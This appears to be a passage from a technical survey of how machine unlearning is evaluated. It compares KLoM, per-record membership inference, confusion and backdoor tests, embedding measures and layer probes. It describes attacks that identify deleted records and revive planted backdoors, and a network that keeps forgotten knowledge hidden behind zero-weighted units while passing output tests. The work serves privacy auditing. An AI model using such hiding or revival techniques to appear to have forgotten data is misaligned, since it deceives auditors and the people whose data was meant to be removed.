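The measure also accounts for overlap between the forgotten data and the remaining data, because it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Georgiev, Park and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from Harry Potter, "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". A language model that had never seen the books might be able to complete it, because other books contain similar sentences. In that case, an unlearned model that couldn't complete it would have forgotten too much, and its divergence from the retrained model would be above 0.

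Output comparisons still vary between retrained models, and averaging can still hide a failure to forget one example. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two retrained models give the correct one probabilities of 60% and 80% for a certain photograph. The divergence between their outputs is 0.10 nats, although neither model has seen the photograph. If an unlearned model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the divergence between it and the first retrained model is 1.18 nats, which suggests that the unlearned model retains information about the photograph. But if these two models agree perfectly on the other 99 photographs to be forgotten, the average divergence is only 0.012 nats.

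The choice of inputs also matters, because an average over test images, like the one Mahdavi and colleagues report, doesn't cover the forgotten records.

### KLoM

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, address both problems with a measure called KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". A margin is how far a model's score for the correct label exceeds its scores for the other labels. KLoM takes four steps:

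1. Train many models on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Retrain many models on the retain set alone.
3. For one record, collect the margins from both groups of models.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions of margins, then repeat for the next record.

For a record $x$,

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\left(P^x_r\,\|\,P^x_u\right)$$

where $P^x_r$ and $P^x_u$ are the distributions of its margin among the retrained and the unlearned models. Georgiev and colleagues used 100 models in each group. They report the 95th percentile over records as well as the mean, so a small share of badly forgotten records can still show up. They also calculate both figures for retained and unseen records, which exposes damage to the rest of the model.

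On image classifiers, earlier unlearning methods often scored worse overall than the unmodified original model. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to "missing targets". Many methods raise the model's error on the forgotten records, but the developer doesn't know what error a retrained model would have on them. Different records reach that error at different times, so whenever the developer stops, the error is too high on some records and too low on others.

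To test this explanation, they trained original models to match a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. This brought KLoM close to the level of full retraining with less than 5% of the computation. They conclude that a small change to the original model's weights can give nearly the same predictions as retraining.

However, matching outputs may not be enough. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched an English model's outputs but relearned Korean much faster than the English model learned it. KLoM can't detect this difference because it depends only on outputs.

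### Membership tests for each record

Membership inference can also work record by record. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) distinguish such attacks from the more common "population" attack, which applies one rule to every record, such as a threshold on the model's confidence. Some photographs are easy for any model to classify and others are hard, so in a population attack, high confidence may mean that the model has memorized the photograph or only that the photograph is easy.

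For example, suppose a tester has 100 retrained models, 100 unlearned models and two forgotten photographs. A model that gives probability $p$ to a photograph's correct label scores $\ln(p/(1-p))$ on that photograph. Within each group of models, the scores for a photograph follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Photograph | Mean score, retrained models | Mean score, unlearned models | KL divergence |
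|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | −1 (a probability of 27%) | 2 (88%) | 4.5 nats |
| Ordinary | 3 (95%) | 0 (50%) | 4.5 nats |
| Average score | 1 | 1 | |

The average scores match, but the unlearned models retain information about the unusual photograph, and their confidence on the ordinary one is now too low. The divergence for each photograph is the squared difference between the means divided by twice the variance, or $3^2/2=4.5$. This is the formula used earlier for models with added noise, but here the variance comes from differences between training runs, so the same difference in means would give a smaller divergence if retrained models varied more.

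A tester can also guess which group a model came from. The guess is right 93% of the time with a separate threshold for each photograph, set halfway between the two groups' means, but at most 59% of the time with one threshold for both photographs.

Hayes and colleagues found a similar contrast in real models. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from a single class, producing 10,240 unlearned models. For each image, their test, U-LiRA, fits one bell curve to the scores of 128 models that had unlearned it and another to the scores of 128 that had never trained on it. It then predicts that a new model belongs to the group whose curve makes its score more likely.

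Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both more than 85% accurate. For the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 60%, while U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify. One method also made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify, although their owners hadn't requested unlearning. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the population attack, which needs less compute, may be good enough for comparing methods, but not for measuring how much privacy they provide.

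Triantafillou and colleagues used error rates like these to score the NeurIPS competition. If a tester mistakes one group for the other at rates FPR and FNR, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ from the definition of certified unlearning is

$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

With 7% errors in each direction and a negligible $\delta$, this gives $\ln(0.93/0.07)\approx2.6$ for either photograph in the example. The organisers tried many thresholds and pairs of thresholds for each record and kept the largest estimate. Each additional 0.5 of $\hat\varepsilon$ halved the record's contribution to the final score. A better attack could still yield a larger value, so a low estimate doesn't guarantee that the true $\varepsilon$ is low.

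The estimates revealed failures that average accuracy had missed. Several methods were about equally close to retraining in accuracy on the forget set but scored very differently on this test. The competition used 512 models per group, and the later analysis used 1,024. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the test can take far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The test makes sense only for validating a method that developers will use many times, and only if the results carry over to new forget sets.

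U-LiRA has two further weaknesses. Hayes and colleagues warn that if an unlearning method produces scores that don't follow a bell curve, the attack fails for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Georgiev and colleagues object that a method would pass if it turned every model into a random guesser. Hayes and colleagues' pseudocode avoids this second problem by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones, but in their image experiments the models in both groups had gone through unlearning, so the objection applies there. KLoM avoids the problem because its reference models are retrained and make useful predictions.

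### Planting a property in the forget set

A tester can reduce the number of models by planting something in the forget set that a model couldn't learn from the retain set. Goel and colleagues do this in their Interclass Confusion test:

1. Pick two classes, such as cats and dogs, and take the same number of training images from each.
2. Swap their labels, so that these cats count as dogs and these dogs as cats.
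3. Train the original model on all the data, including the mislabelled images.
4. Unlearn the mislabelled images.
5. Count how often the model still takes one class for the other.

Confusion on the mislabelled images is a sign of memorisation, while confusion on new images means the false pattern has spread. The test counts only mistakes between the two classes, which Goel and colleagues call "targeted error". A model that guesses at random among ten classes has an error of 90% but a targeted error of 10%.

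The order and scale of hidden units don't affect the test result, and testers can compare models with different architectures. Heavy confusion shows that unlearning has failed, but the test is deliberately one-sided, so a pass doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded. Goel and colleagues argue that a network with random weights should pass because it contains nothing from the forget set, although it would score badly on L2 distance from a retrained model. The tester therefore has to check the model's general accuracy separately. A retrained model is still useful as a baseline, since any classifier will mistake some cats for dogs.

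The test also shows why erasing information may not be enough. Suppose half the cat images are labelled as dogs and half the dog images as cats. The original model, trained on these labels, will be close to 50% accurate on new images of cats and dogs. A model retrained without the mislabelled images should do much better, so a successful unlearning method has to learn to tell cats from dogs as well as remove the effect of the wrong labels. In the experiments, methods that changed only the final layer removed little of the information, because the earlier layers had also learned from the mislabelled images.

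In a backdoor test, the tester instead adds a mark, such as a small square in the corner, to each image in the forget set and gives all the marked images the same label. After unlearning, the mark should no longer trigger that label. Wei and colleagues' account of overlap suggests that backdoors may be too easy to forget. If no retained image has the mark, the link between mark and label is unique to the forget set, so a method can remove it without having to separate memorised details from patterns that the retained data shares, which is the difficult part of an ordinary unlearning request.

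The objection applies only partly to the confusion test. The mislabelled images are ordinary photographs of cats, so a method can't remove the confusion by suppressing a feature that only the forget set has. But the cats in the retain set are all labelled correctly, so any further training on it helps to correct the confusion.

In an ordinary unlearning request, the retained data mostly supports the forgotten images' labels, so a retrained model still gives most of those images their original label, as in the experiment by Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues. With the swapped labels used in the confusion test, a retrained model would rarely predict the label each image was given, and nearly every forgotten image would have a high memorisation score. A method can pass that test and still fail to forget the few memorised records in a forget set that mostly shares its patterns with the retained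 data. The grouped memorisation evaluation is designed to detect this failure.

### Comparing embeddings

RULER's main measure, $M_2$, checks whether forgotten records' embeddings match a retrained model's as well as retained records' do. Cosma and Finke also define a measure that includes the unchanged original model as a control:

$$M_3=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\left[\mathrm{sim}_{u,r}(x)-\mathrm{sim}_{o,r}(x)\right]$$

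Here $\mathrm{sim}_{u,r}(x)$ is the similarity that $M_2$ uses, and $\mathrm{sim}_{o,r}(x)$ compares the original model with the retrained one in the same way. A positive value means unlearning moved the forgotten records' embeddings closer to where retraining would have put them.

Their fourth measure needs no retrained model. For any record, let $s(x)$ be its similarity to the closest other record in the retain set, with both embeddings from the unlearned model. Then

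$$M_4(x)=\text{the share of retained records } x' \text{ with } s(x')\le s(x)$$

Cosma and Finke expect an average of 0.5 over the forget set if forgotten records look like typical retained ones. They interpret a higher value as residual memory and a lower one as a sign that unlearning pushed the records too far away. Because $M_4$ compares records within one model, reordering the hidden units doesn't change it. Rescaling individual units can change it by giving some units more weight in the cosine.

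They tested four unlearning methods with three sizes of forget set. All the methods passed the usual output checks, with average membership inference accuracy within 5 percentage points of chance and little loss of accuracy on other data. Yet $M_2$ showed a statistically significant gap in 10 of the 12 combinations. Output checks also produced a false alarm on one dataset with a small forget set, where membership inference was right 70% of the time for the retrained model, which had never seen the records.

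However, the evidence from $M_2$ is fragile. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the retained records' mean similarity instead of their median, the number of significant results in a simpler statistical test fell from 12 to 3, and 5 of the 12 gaps changed sign. A different problem with $M_4$ is that 89% of its variation came from differences between datasets. A forget set of unusual records may also score below 0.5 in a properly retrained model. Checking this would require retraining, which would remove $M_4$'s main advantage.

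### Outputs that change while the weights stay the same

An unlearned model's outputs can differ from a retrained model's for reasons other than remembered data. Many image classifiers, including ResNets, have batch-normalisation layers, which use a stored mean and variance to rescale the values passing through the network. These statistics are calculated from the data used in training, not set by gradient steps. A retrained model's statistics come only from retained data, while an unlearned model has whatever statistics the unlearning procedure left in place.

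Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, recalculated the statistics on retained data without changing any weights. Of the 263 released models whose published accuracies they could reproduce, they repeated the recalculation ten times for 221. In 47 of these, accuracy on the forget set shifted by more than 1.2 percentage points, a typical difference between seeds in their main set of audited models. Eight of those 47 came from a method whose average hardly moved, so a result for a method may not hold for a particular model.

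The effect on published verdicts was small. One model had passed because its accuracies on the forget and test sets differed by 4.14 points, within the benchmark's limit of 5. After recalculation they differed by 5.73 points, and it failed. In total, 12 verdicts changed, but only 4 of the changes were larger than recalculation can cause when nothing has been removed, and only 2 of those held in all ten repetitions.

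Shen and Li also checked whether the stored statistics carried traces of the removed data. Including all the removed images in the recalculation changed accuracy on the forget set by only 0.057 points. The better explanation is that the statistics were out of date, because the network had collected them before unlearning changed its weights.

The finding also weakens the case for comparing weights. Two networks with identical weights give identical outputs only if their stored normalisation statistics also match, and a distance between weights ignores those statistics. This problem doesn't affect most language models, because their normalisation stores no such statistics.

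### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score based on outputs can show that a network's hidden layers have forgotten. Take a retrained model whose last hidden layer computes the values $h_r(x)$, which the weights $W_r$ turn into outputs. Now add the original model's hidden units, with values $h_o(x)$, and connect them to the output with weights of zero:

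$$\begin{pmatrix}W_r & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h_r(x)\\h_o(x)\end{pmatrix}=W_r\,h_r(x)$$

The combined network gives the retrained model's outputs for every input, so it would pass any output test perfectly. But its hidden layer still contains everything in the original model's hidden layer. Nobody would build such a network by accident, but a developer could realistically create a simpler version by deleting the output for a forgotten class. Accuracy on that class would drop to zero, while the hidden layers would stay the same.

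How much this matters depends on what kind of access people have to the model. Someone who can only query it can't use features that don't affect its outputs, but someone who downloads the weights can reconnect those features or train on top of them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend testing each layer with probes, which are small linear classifiers trained to separate forgotten from retained data. They compare the unlearned model's result with the range for several models retrained with different seeds. They don't aim for zero success because a probe may recognise a forgotten class even in a retrained model, through features it shares with other classes. The range accounts for variation between retrained models, and a newly trained probe can adapt to the order and scale of the hidden units. But a linear probe can miss information that the layer stores in a more complicated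 form.

Their case study used a backdoor in a ResNet-18. The developer knew of only 10% of the marked images, so the other 90% stayed in the retain set and the backdoor still worked 76% to 100% of the time after retraining. A planted backdoor is therefore easy to forget only if the forget set contains all the marked images. Editing one layer cut the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but one to ten steps of further training restored the backdoor.

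In one trial, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 marked images was enough to bring the backdoor back. The same step produced almost no backdoor behavior in a model that had never had the backdoor, which shows that the step revived the backdoor instead of teaching it. Relearning tests without such a control can mislead. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a language model on TOFU questions about some fictional authors and found that it got better at questions about other fictional authors it had never seen.

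A model that perfectly matches retraining can still reveal whose data was deleted if an attacker also has the old model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by deleting records exactly from linear models. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance at identifying deleted records. With both models, an attacker could rank a deleted record above another record 95% of the time after a batch of 250 deletions, and almost always after a single deletion. No comparison with a retrained model would detect this leak, because it comes from releasing both versions.

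### How well common criteria track retraining

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* examines whether common criteria agree with one another. It covers 234 unlearned models, which six methods produced from three models that answer questions about images. For each, it measures the distance from the retrained model's accuracy:

$$D=|A^u_f-A^r_f|+|A^u_k-A^r_k|$$

where $A_f$ and $A_k$ are accuracy on the forget set and the retain set, and $u$ and $r$ mark the unlearned and the retrained model. A useful criterion should rise and fall with $D$.

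The success of membership inference had no clear correlation with $D$ (−0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.06), though per-record tests might do better than the population attack used here. In one setting, the attack scored 0.19 on the retrained model and 0.01 on the original, where 0 means chance. Treating lower scores as better would therefore have ranked the original model, which had learned the data, above the retrained model, which had never seen it.

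Two measures that need a retrained model did better. L2 distance between hidden activations had a correlation of 0.58 with $D$, and a symmetrical version of KL divergence between predictions had a correlation of 0.36. But both measures mainly separated models that unlearning had ruined from the rest. Among the 170 models that still answered at least 70% of the retained questions correctly, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.19.

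Of these 170 models, 78% were closer than the original to the retrained model in accuracy, but 94% were further from it in hidden activations. The methods may have suppressed answers without removing the underlying knowledge. But activation distance has some of the same faults as weight distance, including that it grows with any change, harmful or not. The typical model's activations were 13% to 31% further from the retrained model's than the original's were, depending on the setting. By Pythagoras's theorem, a change at right angles to the gap between the original and retrained models' activations would have this effect if it were about 0.5 to 0.85 times as long as the gap, whether or not the model had forgotten anything.

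Reordering the multiple-choice answers gave more direct evidence. On one set of science questions, after training with shuffled answers, the unlearned models got some forgotten questions wrong in one order, and they answered 25% of these correctly in every other order tested. The retrained model did so for 6%. On the other benchmark the figures were close, at 9% and 7%.

No criterion is reliable if the forget set and retain set overlap. One benchmark had 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split would have left copies of about half the questions in the forget set in the retain set too. The researchers removed the duplicates before training.

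### What each test needs, detects and misses

| Test | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between predictions | One retrained model and a choice of inputs | Overall differences in predictions, including excessive forgetting | A few remembered records in a large set; information that doesn't affect outputs |
| KLoM | About 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models | Records on which unlearning and retraining give different margins | Information that doesn't affect outputs; faults specific to one released model |
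| Per-record membership tests | Hundreds or thousands of models | Individual records that remain identifiable | Leaks that only a stronger attack would find; information that doesn't affect outputs |
| Interclass Confusion test | Mislabelled images in the original training data | Confusion that only the forget set taught | Memorised records with correct labels |
| Backdoor test | Marked images in the original training data | A mark that still triggers its label | Failure to separate memorised from shared patterns; a dormant backdoor |
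| $M_2$ | A retrained model with the same seed, trained without batches | Small shifts in forgotten records' embeddings | Traces in earlier layers; effects smaller than the variation from batch order |
| $M_4$ | The unlearned model and both sets of data | Forgotten records unusually close to retained ones, or far from them | Memory that doesn't change how close records are |
| Layer probes | Several retrained models and access to hidden layers | Information that a linear classifier can read in a tested layer | Information in other layers or in a more complicated form |
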